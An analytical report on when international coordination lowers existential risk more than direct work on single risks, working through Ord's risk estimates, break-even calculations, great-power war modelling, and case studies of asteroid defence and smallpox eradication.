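# When global coordination reduces existential risk more than work on particular risks

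## The choice between coordination and direct work

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Such a loss could result from an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent worldwide tyranny. The definition does not include disasters, however terrible, after which humanity would rebuild. Commonly cited existential risks include engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

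Suppose a foundation has ten million dollars to spend on lowering existential risks, or a government has a small team to assign to them. Either could support global coordination, in which states or firms adjust what they do through agreements, shared rules or joint institutions to reach a result that none would reach alone. Either could instead support direct work on the technical or practical causes of one risk. Coordination may lower many risks a little, while direct work may lower one risk a lot. Which does more depends on facts that differ from risk to risk.

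The Biological Weapons Convention, under which states renounce germ weapons, is an example of coordination. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord, reports that in 2020 the convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. A funder could pay people to press governments for a larger secretariat. Another example is the series of international meetings on AI that the British government began in 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration.

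Astronomers who look for asteroids on a collision course with the Earth are doing direct work. Metagenomic sequencing is also direct work. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord describes it as one of the most promising defences against pandemics. A laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as waste water, and looks for an unfamiliar sequence that grows exponentially from week to week. This could detect a new pathogen before anyone had symptoms.

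### Risk factors and the next unit of effort

A risk factor is a condition that is unlikely to end humanity itself but makes other catastrophes more likely or harder to survive. War between great powers is the standard example, because it drives weapons programmes and destroys the cooperation that states would need in other emergencies. A security factor lowers existential risk across several catastrophes, as stable relations between the great powers presumably do. Much of the case for coordination is a case for removing risk factors and building security factors.

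Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that ruling out great-power war for the coming century would remove something like a tenth of all existential risk. He estimates the total at 1 in 6, so the reduction would be 1 in 60, far more than the risk he attributes to asteroids and volcanoes together. Reductions of this kind overlap, so they can't simply be added up. Ord is also wary of stories in which two rare disasters strike at once, since two independent events with a 1 in 100 chance each have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of coinciding. A risk factor does most of its harm by making the largest risks somewhat worse. If the strain of climate change on international relations made a 1 in 10 risk from AI a tenth larger, that would add one percentage point of risk. Ord's rough guess for climate change as a risk factor was lower, between 0.1% and 1%.

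None of this settles where the next ten million dollars should go. The tenth of total risk in Ord's example is the value of abolishing great-power war entirely, which no funder can do. A funder can only make war slightly less likely, perhaps undetectably so. Ord called the idea of risk factors dangerous for this reason. Almost everything affects a very large factor, so one more person working on it may contribute very little, and people who care about existential risk could drift into generic good works that plenty of others already support. He advised asking what marginal change one would like to see in how the world as a whole divides its attention.

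The better choice between coordination and direct work can change even if the risks stay the same. The MacArthur Foundation used to supply about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. Ord recounts that experts had to leave the field after it withdrew. The withdrawal probably made the next grant more valuable, although it didn't make nuclear war a more important problem. The question throughout is where the next grant, working year or diplomatic favour would reduce risk most, and the answer is compatible with any view about which field matters more in total.

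### Where the boundary blurs

Arms control is hard to classify as either coordination or direct work. New START, the treaty that capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, was coordination because it was an agreement between states. It was also about as direct an approach to nuclear war as anyone has found, since the size of the arsenals is a practical cause of the danger. Verification tools are hard to classify too. Building a detector that lets an inspector confirm a warhead is genuine, without learning its design, is a physics problem, but the detector reduces no risk until two governments agree to let inspectors use it.

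A workable test is whether a project would still lower the risk if no other state or firm changed its behaviour. An asteroid telescope would, so it is direct work. The warhead detector lowers the risk only if others change what they do, so its cost belongs in the coordination budget. Some projects need to be split between the two. A country that sequences its waste water protects its own people whatever its neighbours do, but the neighbours benefit only if its government shares the results.

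People often fail to distinguish coordination on a single risk from coordination that affects many. A treaty on nuclear warheads mostly affects nuclear war, while a lasting improvement in relations between the United States and China might affect nearly every existential risk. The claim that coordination lowers all risks at once fits broad projects far better than narrow ones, but broad projects are generally harder to achieve.

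### From Bostrom to a forum argument

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended both a framework for international action and support for programmes aimed at specific risks, such as mapping asteroids, but he offered no rule for dividing a budget between them. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gave an economic reason to expect too little of both kinds of work. Safety from extinction is a global public good, which benefits all countries, including those that don't contribute, and most of the people who would benefit are not yet born.

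Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) added the terms "risk factor" and "security factor" and a table of risk estimates. Ord put the world's spending on targeted work against existential risk at less than 0.001% of gross world product, and he blamed part of the shortfall on weak global coordination. If he is right, coordination would also help pay for direct work.

Two commenters discussed this choice in 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a major topic. The one who favored coordination argued that failures to coordinate play a part in almost every existential risk scenario, including nuclear war, bioterrorism, climate change, and AI. The same commenter also argued that humanity has only one chance, so an approach that is certain to work must be better than one with a 10% chance of working.

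The critic answered that few people would take a certain $10 over a 10% chance of $1,000,000, even if the offer came only once. Similarly, an action that is sure to cut total risk by 0.1% does worse than one with a 10% chance of cutting it by 10%, because the second action's expected cut is 1%. The advocate accepted that the size of the effect matters but suggested more caution where lives are at stake. The critic replied that a 90% chance of saving 500 people saves 450 on average, so anyone who prefers to save 400 for certain gives up an average of 50 lives.

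The advocate was left claiming that coordination "will always be greater" in its effect because it affects every risk. This does not follow. An action that affects every risk may lower each one only slightly, and the total can easily be less than a large reduction in the biggest risk. It is also odd to treat coordination as the certain option, given how often negotiations fail. The advocate could have made a better case by claiming only that coordination does more when the risks are many and similar in size, which the critic was happy to grant.

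The critic, who leaned towards direct work on AI, then named three findings that would change that view:

- AI is less dangerous than the critic expected, so that existential risk is spread over several sources.
- Technical work on AI safety is further along than the critic believed, so that effort should move to coordination or to the next largest risk. The critic took that to be pandemics, and thought them more responsive to cooperation between governments.
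- AI is so dangerous that nobody can solve the technical problem of controlling it, and coordination is the only solution left.

Greater danger from AI therefore does not consistently favor either coordination or direct work. The case for coordination is stronger if AI is a small part of the total risk, or if technical research can't reduce the risk from AI. The case for direct work is strongest when AI makes up much of the total and research can still reduce it. If research can't help, an agreement not to build certain systems would, but a general improvement in diplomatic relations might not.

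### Ord's estimates as inputs

Any such comparison depends on how large the various risks are. Ord's 2020 table is the most convenient starting point because it covers the whole field. Its figures are one person's judgements, now more than six years old, of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. This report uses them as inputs to examples. The last column shows the direction of change Ord reported in February 2024, when he declined to issue new numbers.

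| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, 2020 | Direction, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed (pandemics in general) |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | No update |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | No update |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | No update |
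| Total | 1 in 6 | No new figure |

The rows add up to about 19%, slightly more than 1 in 6, because Ord rounded them and the chances overlap. "Other human-made risks" includes lasting dystopias and nanotechnology. Together with the unforeseen risks, it accounts for over five percentage points, and direct work can do little about a risk that nobody has identified.

Ord reached the AI figure by multiplying two guesses: a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Technical safety research affects the second number, whereas an agreement to delay could affect both. It is less clear which dangers the figure includes. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, notes that "unaligned AI" might cover only systems that pursue their own goals, or also systems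 that faithfully serve a malicious operator, or even systems that destabilize nuclear deterrence as a side effect. This matters when choosing between coordination and direct work because research that makes a system obey its operator does not protect against a malicious operator.

Ord wrote that each estimate could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low. For AI, that means a risk between 1 in 30, the same as his estimate for engineered pandemics, and 3 in 10, well above all the other risks combined. MichaelA suspected that even a factor of 3 was too narrow for most of these risks, which seems right for any risk without a track record.

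Judging by the reasons for Ord's 2024 update, a fair part of what changed between 2020 and 2024 was the state of coordination. Climate risk fell partly because emissions were no longer on the worst path, and partly because scientists narrowed their estimate of the warming likely to follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Nuclear risk rose with the Russian invasion of Ukraine, the coming expiry of New START (due in February 2026) and the collapse in funding. On pandemics, Ord weighed the development of several vaccines within a year against the weak performance of health institutions and continued research that makes pathogens more dangerous. On AI, he saw the race between the largest technology companies as bad and governments' new interest as good.

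More recent work has mostly added doubt. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies the optimizer's curse to such rankings. When someone ranks many uncertain estimates, the top one probably ranks first partly because it was overestimated. In titotal's simulation, the ranking overstated the probability of the top threat by a median factor of more than 50,000, which would reduce Ord's 1 in 10 for AI to below 1 in 500,000. That factor deserves little weight, since titotal calls it highly uncertain, possibly by orders of magnitude in either direction, and disclaims any scientific rigour. But the optimizer's curse is a real effect, and it matters most where there is the least evidence.

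An error that inflated every row of the table equally would make both kinds of work less valuable without changing their ranking, but an error mainly in the AI row would change the ranking, because it would remove the main reason to concentrate on one risk. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects such figures as a guide for governments but accepts that governments have to set priorities somehow. Funders do too, so it is probably sensible for them to run the comparison with several sets of numbers and see whether the ranking changes.

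The first step is to calculate the break-even cut, the proportional reduction in one risk that direct work must achieve to equal what coordination achieves across all the risks. The next steps are to check whether safety depends on many actors or on one, and whether competition would cancel the gains from safety work. Past agreements then give some idea of whether states would sign a new one and keep it. The remaining factors are timing, the ways coordination can itself raise risk, and cost. The full comparison can then be applied to engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

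## Calculating the effect of each across several risks

Suppose the same budget could pay for coordination or for direct work on one risk. Let R be total existential risk, and let s be the share of R that comes from that one risk. Direct work that cuts that risk by a proportion d lowers total risk by d × s × R. For example, if AI made up half of all existential risk, cutting AI risk by a tenth would lower total risk by a twentieth.

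Coordination may cut some risks more than others. Let c be the average proportional cut, weighting each risk by its size, so that a successful agreement lowers total risk by c × R. If the agreement succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt changes nothing, the expected reduction is p × c × R. Direct work does better when d × s × R is greater than p × c × R. Dividing both sides by s × R gives the condition:

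d > p × c / s

The right-hand side is the break-even cut. Because R cancels, this cut depends on the risk shares and not on the size of the total risk. The proportion d is also an expected value, so a research programme with a 1 in 10 chance of halving a risk counts as a 5% cut. Discounting the agreement for possible failure but not the research would bias the comparison.

The figures in the next table are this report's own calculations from Ord's 2020 estimates. Those estimates sum to about 19%, and AI accounts for 10 percentage points of that, or 53% of the total. If coordination were certain to cut every risk by 5%, it would lower total risk by about 0.95 percentage points. Direct work on AI would have to cut AI risk by about 9.5% to achieve the same reduction.

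| Target of direct work | Risk share | Break-even cut if coordination is certain to succeed | Break-even cut if it has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 53% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pandemics | 17.5% | 28.5% | 5.7% |
| One of five equal risks | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | About 950% | About 190% |

On these figures, even eliminating the risk of nuclear war would reduce total existential risk by less than the 20% chance of an agreement would. The same holds for any risk whose share is smaller than p × c. Work on nuclear war could match that chance only by lowering other risks as well, and Ord's row for nuclear war leaves those effects out.

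In the AI row, the lower chance of success makes the break-even cut modest rather than demanding, but direct safety research may still be unable to achieve it. *A Critique of The Precipice* argues that some existential risks seem to differ wildly in tractability, meaning how far extra effort can reduce them, and cites unaligned AI as a poorly understood risk. A 1.9% cut in a poorly understood risk may be harder to achieve than a 5.7% cut in a risk with known remedies. The formula also assumes that the two projects cost the same and that their effects last equally long.

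### Adding risks together

The formula adds the risks, but if they are independent, the chance of surviving the century is the product of the chances of surviving each one. On Ord's figures that product is about 82%, so total risk is 17.8% rather than the 19% that adding gives. Multiplying instead of adding in the example moves the break-even cut for AI from 9.5% to 9.2%, and the one for engineered pandemics from 28.5% to 29.6%. These corrections are tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

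Interactions between risks matter more when the risks are large. Two independent risks of 50% each leave a 25% chance of survival. Eliminating one raises that chance to 50%, a gain of 25 points, and eliminating the other as well raises it to 100%, a gain of 50. Removing a risk is worth more when the others are small, because humanity is then more likely to survive them. This favours coordination, which can reduce several risks at once. Simply adding up the reductions in each risk would make halving both look equal to eliminating one, but halving both raises the chance of survival to 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, compared with 50% for eliminating one.

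Risks are also correlated. Suppose AI and engineered pandemics each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but both catastrophes would happen in the same tenth of possible futures, those in which the great powers have become enemies. Total risk is then 10%, not 20%. Preventing only the AI catastrophe would not reduce that total, because the pandemic would still happen, while preventing the enmity would remove the whole risk. The real overlap is surely far from complete, but any overlap makes direct work on one risk worth less than its row in the table suggests and strengthens the case for coordination that deals with the common cause.

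Many agreements would do nothing about some risks, which the average cut c can hide, and c falls sharply if AI is one of those risks. On Ord's figures, an agreement that cut every risk except AI by 5% would have an average cut of only 2.4%, and direct work on AI would match it by cutting AI risk by 4.5%. A treaty that halved the risk from nuclear war and did nothing else would lower total risk by about 0.25% of its present level. Safety research could match that by cutting AI risk by 0.5%.

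### When projects change each other's value

A foundation usually has to choose between projects, but a government might be able to pay for several. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that the rule of funding every project whose benefit exceeds its cost fails when the projects are large compared with the economy.

They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe as the largest fraction of consumption that society would permanently give up to avert it. The cost is the fraction it would have to give up. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert either one alone, but only 60% to avert both. Averting each one costs 35%.

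Each project is worth doing on its own, because its benefit of 40% exceeds its cost of 35%. But a society that has already given up 35% is poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts it more. On Martin and Pindyck's welfare scale, where scores closer to zero are better, averting neither catastrophe scores −5, averting both scores −4.73 and averting just one scores −4.62. Society therefore does best to avert only one, even though the two catastrophes are identical.

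Their general result is that benefits add while costs multiply, when both are measured in utility (how much the consumption matters to people's welfare). Each project society takes on therefore makes the others harder to justify. Starting with the worst catastrophe can also be a mistake. In an example with three catastrophes, society should avert the largest if it can avert only one, but the best plan overall is to avert the two smaller ones and leave the largest alone.

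The answer also depends on how much people dislike large losses. Martin and Pindyck made rough estimates for seven catastrophes, including a climate catastrophe and bioterrorism. If people are moderately averse to risk, society should avert five of the seven, all except the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. If they are more averse, it should avert the climate catastrophe, which is unlikely but severe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms.

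Coordination does fairly well in this framework, because Martin and Pindyck treat a policy that lowers several catastrophes at once as a single project with a single cost. In the two-catastrophe example, their welfare formula implies that an agreement averting both for one payment would beat averting one for 35%, as long as the agreement cost less than about 57% of consumption. (That threshold is a calculation from their formula, not a figure they give.)

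Their model needs care when applied to existential risk, because it covers catastrophes that reduce consumption and can happen repeatedly. With the risk aversion they assume, losing all consumption would be infinitely bad, which would make sensible comparisons impossible. In the two-catastrophe example, people would pay 33% to avert a catastrophe if it were the only one, but 40% when a second is coming, because they expect to be poorer and to feel each loss more. With extinction, a second danger instead makes averting the first less valuable, since humanity may not survive to benefit.

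Martin and Pindyck accept that the ordinary rule works for a small number of small projects. A foundation with ten million dollars can therefore ignore the rising hurdle, but a government planning to spend several percent of national income on catastrophic risks can't.

### Great-power war as a risk factor

It is especially hard to estimate c when coordination works by reducing a risk factor. Ord measures a risk factor's contribution as total existential risk as things stand, minus total existential risk if the factor were at its minimum. For great-power war, with X standing for an existential catastrophe and W for such a war, the contribution is:

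P(X) − P(X | no W)

Great-power war's contribution to existential risk equals P(W) × [P(X | W) − P(X | no W)], the chance of war multiplied by the extra risk that a war would bring. Ord guesses that this contribution is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. If the chance of war is about a third, his guess implies that existential risk is 15% in a century without such a war and 20% with one.

In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, Stephen Clare, posting as poppinfresh (2022), tried to build an estimate from its parts. Clare read several book-length reviews of research on war, spoke to about 20 experts and concentrated on the United States, China, India and Russia. Clare's best guesses were a 35% chance of a serious, direct war between great powers by 2100, and a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War.

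Clare then traced the ways a war could end in an existential catastrophe and gave each step a probability. A nuclear war would first have to cause a severe nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks out sunlight and harvests fail. Clare put the chance of that at perhaps 5% after a large exchange, lower than the researcher Luisa Rodriguez's estimate of 11%, because scientists dispute the studies behind her figure. A victorious power might also impose its values on the world forever. Clare put the chance of a global totalitarian takeover after a war at 1% and the chance that it would then become permanent at 1%, for a combined chance of 1 in 10,000. Clare also estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a war would leave humanity too weak to survive a later disaster.

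More than 99% of the risk in the model comes from weapons that nobody has invented yet. Clare used a separate chain of probabilities for a century with a great-power war and for one without:

| Step | No great-power war | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents transformative new weapons | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Someone deploys them | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

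The overall result was a 1% to 2% chance of an existential disaster by 2100. Clare remarked that this agreed well with Ord's estimate, but the match is weaker than it looks because Clare's total appears to include disasters in a century without a great-power war. The risk of those disasters would remain if such a war were impossible.

If we take 60% for the invention of new weapons and the midpoint of every other range, the risk is about 3.8% with a war and 0.8% without one. Given a 35% chance of war, the total is about 1.9%, which is within Clare's range. Ruling out war would reduce it to 0.8%, so war contributes about 1.1 points by Ord's measure, not 1.9.

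A very successful diplomatic programme might lower the probability of war by a tenth, from 35% to 31.5%. This would reduce existential risk by between 0.11 and 0.17 percentage points, depending on whether one uses the illustration above or Ord's guess. Direct work on AI would have to cut AI risk by between 1.1% and 1.7% to match this.

The model leaves out the effects of international tension short of war, because Clare was unsure even whether they raise or lower risk. Tension hampers cooperation and drives weapons programmes, but it may also speed up work on defences and lead rival countries to adopt different policies, so that they don't all make the same mistake. The omission is serious because much of the general case for coordination depends on the claim that better relations lower other risks.

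Several academics whom Clare consulted disliked the model, partly because it leaves out feedback effects, such as new weapons making countries more hostile. Clare expected some of the probabilities to change by a factor of ten with more research. The model is therefore more useful for showing where the danger comes from than how large it is. If nearly all the risk comes from future weapons, an agreement not to build or deploy them could remove much of that risk without making war less likely.

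### The "1 in 20" estimate

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, guessed more directly that better international cooperation could by itself prevent at least 1 in 20 existential catastrophes from AI and engineered pandemics. The contributor reasoned by analogy with the Cold War, when perhaps a tenth of the situations that almost led to nuclear war would not have arisen if the United States and the Soviet Union had committed to arms control earlier.

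Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics add up to 13.3 percentage points, so preventing 1 in 20 of those catastrophes would lower total risk by 0.67 points. The next table shows the reduction if the 1-in-20 guess is too high or too low by a factor of four or five.

| Catastrophes prevented | Fall in total risk | Break-even cut for AI | Break-even cut for engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
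| 1 in 100 | 0.13 points | 1.3% | 4% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.67 points | 6.7% | 20% |
| 1 in 5 | 2.7 points | 27% | 80% |

Suppose a funder believes that safety research could cut AI risk by 4%. The better choice then depends on an untested guess about how much coordination would cut the combined risk. Coordination is better if the cut is 5%, and research is better if it is 1%. However, the contributor was only about 60% confident that cooperation could prevent a significant proportion of these catastrophes. If we treat that 60% as coordination's chance of achieving the 5% cut, the break-even cut in AI risk falls to 4%, and the two options tie.

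The Cold War analogy supports only limited conclusions. None of the near misses ended in nuclear war, so they are evidence of how often cooperation might have prevented a scare, but not of how often it would have prevented a catastrophe. They also involved two governments that knew which weapons they were worried about, whereas an engineered pandemic could begin with a small group that no government is watching.

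The figure also applies to a world in which cooperation has already improved. For a single grant, the p in the formula should be the increase in the chance of success that the grant causes. If a grant raised the chance of this degree of cooperation by one percentage point, it would lower total risk by 0.0067 percentage points. Spending the same money on safety research would be better if it cut AI risk by more than about 1 part in 1,500. That threshold is much lower than 6.7%, but a research grant would also achieve only a small part of what the whole field might.

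### Whether existential risk is a list of threats

These calculations all start from a list of separate threats. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that this is a poor way to analyse risk. The harm a hazard does depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are and on how they respond, and failures in one system can set off failures in others.

One of their examples is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a nuclear war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had masked would arrive rapidly, probably with catastrophic effects, even though the spraying might not look like a global catastrophic risk in itself. This risk doesn't obviously fit into any row of Ord's table.

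Cremer and Kemp also think that searching for the single hazard that could kill everyone favours speculative dangers, because it is easier to tell a complete story about them. They think this is partly why AI receives priority over better-documented risks such as climate change. They doubt that Ord's methods justify the scientific authority that a number like 1 in 6 carries with the public.

The objection to lists is a good reason to change the inputs, but it doesn't rule out comparing coordination with direct work. Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much a process or event raises the overall likelihood of human extinction, given the state of the world. The answer is a difference between two total probabilities, like Ord's measure of a risk factor. A funder can still estimate total risk under each option, then choose the one with the lower total. Cremer and Kemp suggest that the field could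 respond to the objection by paying more attention to risk factors.

A risk's share should instead mean the proportion of total risk that would disappear if that risk disappeared. Shares of this kind can add up to more than 100%. In the spraying example, eliminating either nuclear war or the dependence on spraying would prevent the catastrophe, so it counts toward both shares.

Shared vulnerabilities can also make coordination more valuable. Suppose each risk is the chance that a hazard arises multiplied by the chance that society fails to contain it. If weak institutions cause every failure to contain a hazard, reforms that made each failure a tenth less likely would cut every risk by a tenth. But a country can make some of these reforms, such as storing food or strengthening its hospitals, without coordinating with others.

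The objection to the numbers is harder to answer, but repeating the comparison with different figures at least shows which disagreements matter. If Ord's estimate of AI risk could be too high or too low by a factor of three, research would have to cut AI risk by somewhere between about 6.5% and 18.5% to match a guaranteed 5% cut in every risk. Research that would cut AI risk by 20% does better throughout that range and research that would cut it by 5% always does worse, but for a 10% cut the answer depends on whose estimate of AI risk one believes.

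## Checking whether the risk needs many actors to cooperate

An agreement that lowers a risk is worth paying for only if the risk would stay high without it. If one willing country can protect everyone, persuading others to join adds little, and the money should usually go to that country's scientists and engineers. Whether one country can do this depends on how countries' efforts combine.

### How separate efforts combine

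Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good equals the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules that matter in practice. The supply of a best-shot good equals the largest single effort, and the supply of a weakest-link good equals the smallest. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) applied these ideas to relations between states and gave a separate chapter to mutual restraint, in which everyone supplies the good by refraining from the same act. In *Book Review*, Anomaly (2009) describes Barrett's scheme as a spectrum from goods one country can supply to goods that need every country. Slowing climate change falls in between, because it doesn't need Monaco and Montenegro, which emit too little to matter.

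Suppose three countries make efforts of 6, 3 and 1. In the table, x stands for a country's effort and X for the protection all three receive. For mutual restraint, a stands for the number of harmful acts a country commits (again 6, 3 and 1), and an extra unit of effort means one fewer act.

| Type | Formula | Now | Largest contributor adds 1 | Smallest contributor adds 1 | All three add 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
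| Best-shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Weakest-link | X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of efforts | X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 10 | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| Mutual restraint | X = −(a₁ + a₂ + a₃) | −10 | −9 | −9 | −7 |

Under the best-shot rule, an agreement that makes all three countries add one unit of effort wastes two of the three units. It also wastes two under the weakest-link rule, because one unit spent in the weakest country would achieve the same result. The cheapest policy in that case may be aid to one government rather than a treaty among all three. But if all three countries start at 3, everyone's protection rises to 4 only if each country adds a unit.

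Hirshleifer showed that free riding, or living off the efforts of others, is weakest where the good needs everybody to contribute. Under the weakest-link rule, a country that does less than the others reduces its own protection, so it has a reason to match them. Under the best-shot rule, a country can do nothing if it expects someone else to act, and every capable country may wait for another. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this on people who played contribution games in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the theory. A best-shot risk may therefore go unaddressed even though one country could deal with it, but addressing it takes a volunteer, which can sometimes be a funder, rather than a worldwide agreement.

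### Nuclear testing

Mutual restraint follows the same arithmetic as a sum of efforts, but the incentives are worse. Suppose each of three rival countries gains 2 by testing nuclear weapons, because it learns to build better ones, and its tests leave each rival worse off by 3. If all three test, each gets 2 − 3 − 3 = −4. If none tests, each gets 0. But a country always does better by 2 if it tests, whatever the others do. A country that stops on its own drops from −4 to −6, while each of its rivals rises from −4 to −1.

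A test ban is valuable because it makes each country's restraint conditional on the others'. One country can't achieve the same result by spending more at home. Agreement on a test ban is also harder to reach than agreement on a weakest-link good such as disease control, because a country that cheats on a test ban gains something, while a country that lets a disease spread at home mostly hurts itself.

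The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first and any one of them can block it. Most nuclear powers stopped testing in the 1990s anyway, so states can sometimes show restraint without a binding treaty.

### Asteroid defence

One capable state could protect everyone from an asteroid by finding it and pushing it off course. The United States has led the work on both.

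In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects more than 140 metres across by 2020. An object of roughly that size could level a city, according to the Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids*. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 11,373 asteroids of this size and estimates that about 14,000 remain to be found, so the search is about 45% complete. NASA's planetary defence officer put the share at 40% in February 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). The search is much further along for asteroids more than a kilometre across, which matter more for existential risk. Astronomers have found 874 of these, about 95% of the estimated total, and expect to find about 50 more.

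The Planetary Society estimates that finishing the 140-metre search would take another 30 years at the current rate. NASA is building an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to finish it within 10 to 12 years of starting work. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025) reports that funding constraints delayed the planned launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The Space Review reports that the telescope could be ready by autumn 2027.

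In September 2022 NASA tested deflection by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that circles a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes. NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success, according to Channel 24's *В 2022 году человечество протаранило астероид* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system* (2026) puts the change in speed at only about 2.7 millimetres per second. A push that small can be enough if it comes early, because at that speed an object drifts about 85 kilometres off its old course in a year. Deflection therefore depends heavily on finding the asteroid many years ahead. It also depends on having a spacecraft ready, and The Washington Times reports that space officials say humanity currently has no means of deflecting an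 asteroid.

Other countries have helped. Hera, a European spacecraft, reached Dimorphos in November 2026 and found a crater about as wide as the asteroid. Its measurements of the asteroid's mass will show how efficiently DART transferred its momentum. Germany paid about €130 million, or 37% of the mission's funding, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). Europe's help lowers the cost to the United States and improves the science, but the United States could have paid for both DART and Hera. Money for asteroid risk should generally go to telescopes and spacecraft rather than treaties.

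The missed deadline looks like the best-shot problem Hirshleifer described, with a capable country doing too little and no other country taking over. Free riding may be only part of the explanation, since asteroid searches also compete with NASA's other programs for funding.

### Smallpox eradication

Disease eradication is close to a pure weakest-link good. As long as one country had smallpox, travellers could carry it abroad, and all the others had to keep vaccinating. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter in the World Health Organization's history of the campaign, estimates that in 1967, when smallpox was still endemic in 31 countries and territories, 10 to 15 million people caught it and 1.5 to 2 million of them died.

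The World Health Organization's member states voted in 1959 to eradicate smallpox worldwide, on a Soviet proposal, but they set aside no special funds for it. Until 1966 the organization had at most one medical officer working on smallpox at its headquarters and four or five in the field. Member states then approved, by a very narrow margin, $2.4 million for the first year of a stronger campaign, which began in January 1967.

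Eradicating smallpox cost far less than living with it. In 1967 the disease cost developing countries more than $1 billion, nearly all of it in lost output from deaths. Industrialised countries, which had already eliminated smallpox at home, spent about $350 million a year on vaccination, quarantine and related costs to keep it out. The entire eradication campaign, from 1967 to 1979, cost about $298 million, less than industrialised countries were spending each year. Foreign donors paid $98 million, and the countries with smallpox paid about $200 million. The United States was the largest donor, and it saves as much as its total contribution every 26 days.

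By September 1973 only Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia still had endemic smallpox. Bangladesh had stopped transmission in 1970, but refugees brought the virus back after the war of independence. In August 1976 staff contained Ethiopia's last outbreak, in the Ogaden desert. By then, refugees fleeing fighting had carried the disease into Somalia, and the campaign had to move staff and supplies there from many countries. The world's last natural outbreak was in Somalia in October 1977. At that stage an extra dollar spent in Somalia was worth far more to an American than one spent on vaccination in the United States.

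The countries that were the weakest links in eradicating smallpox did not always have strong reasons of their own to act. Some countries in eastern Africa had a mild form of the disease that killed few people, so their governments ranked it below other health problems. The World Health Organization couldn't compel them, so its staff relied on persuasion, sometimes appealing directly to heads of state, and on outside money and expertise. Independent commissions later visited 63 countries to check that the disease had gone, because no country could safely stop vaccinating based only on its neighbours' assurances.

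Technical work was essential too. A freeze-dried vaccine that survived the heat and a simple two-pronged needle reduced smallpox even in countries with poor programmes. Smallpox was also an unusually easy target because it had no animal host, it produced an unmistakable rash, and people who recovered were immune, usually for life. Even so, *Lessons and Benefits* describes the margin between success and failure in several countries as narrow, with luck often deciding the outcome. If a programme with such obvious returns came this close to failing, an international effort against a weakest-link risk could easily fail when its benefits are less certain.

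### When it pays a country to act alone

A large country may gain enough from protecting itself to act without an agreement, even if other countries would gain as well. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that this is true of the United States. They use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution, and find that it justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes, even if future generations count for nothing.

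They consider catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which together imply a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. (Ord's table lists nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000 because humanity would probably recover from most nuclear wars.) They propose measures including a network to detect new pathogens in water, prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

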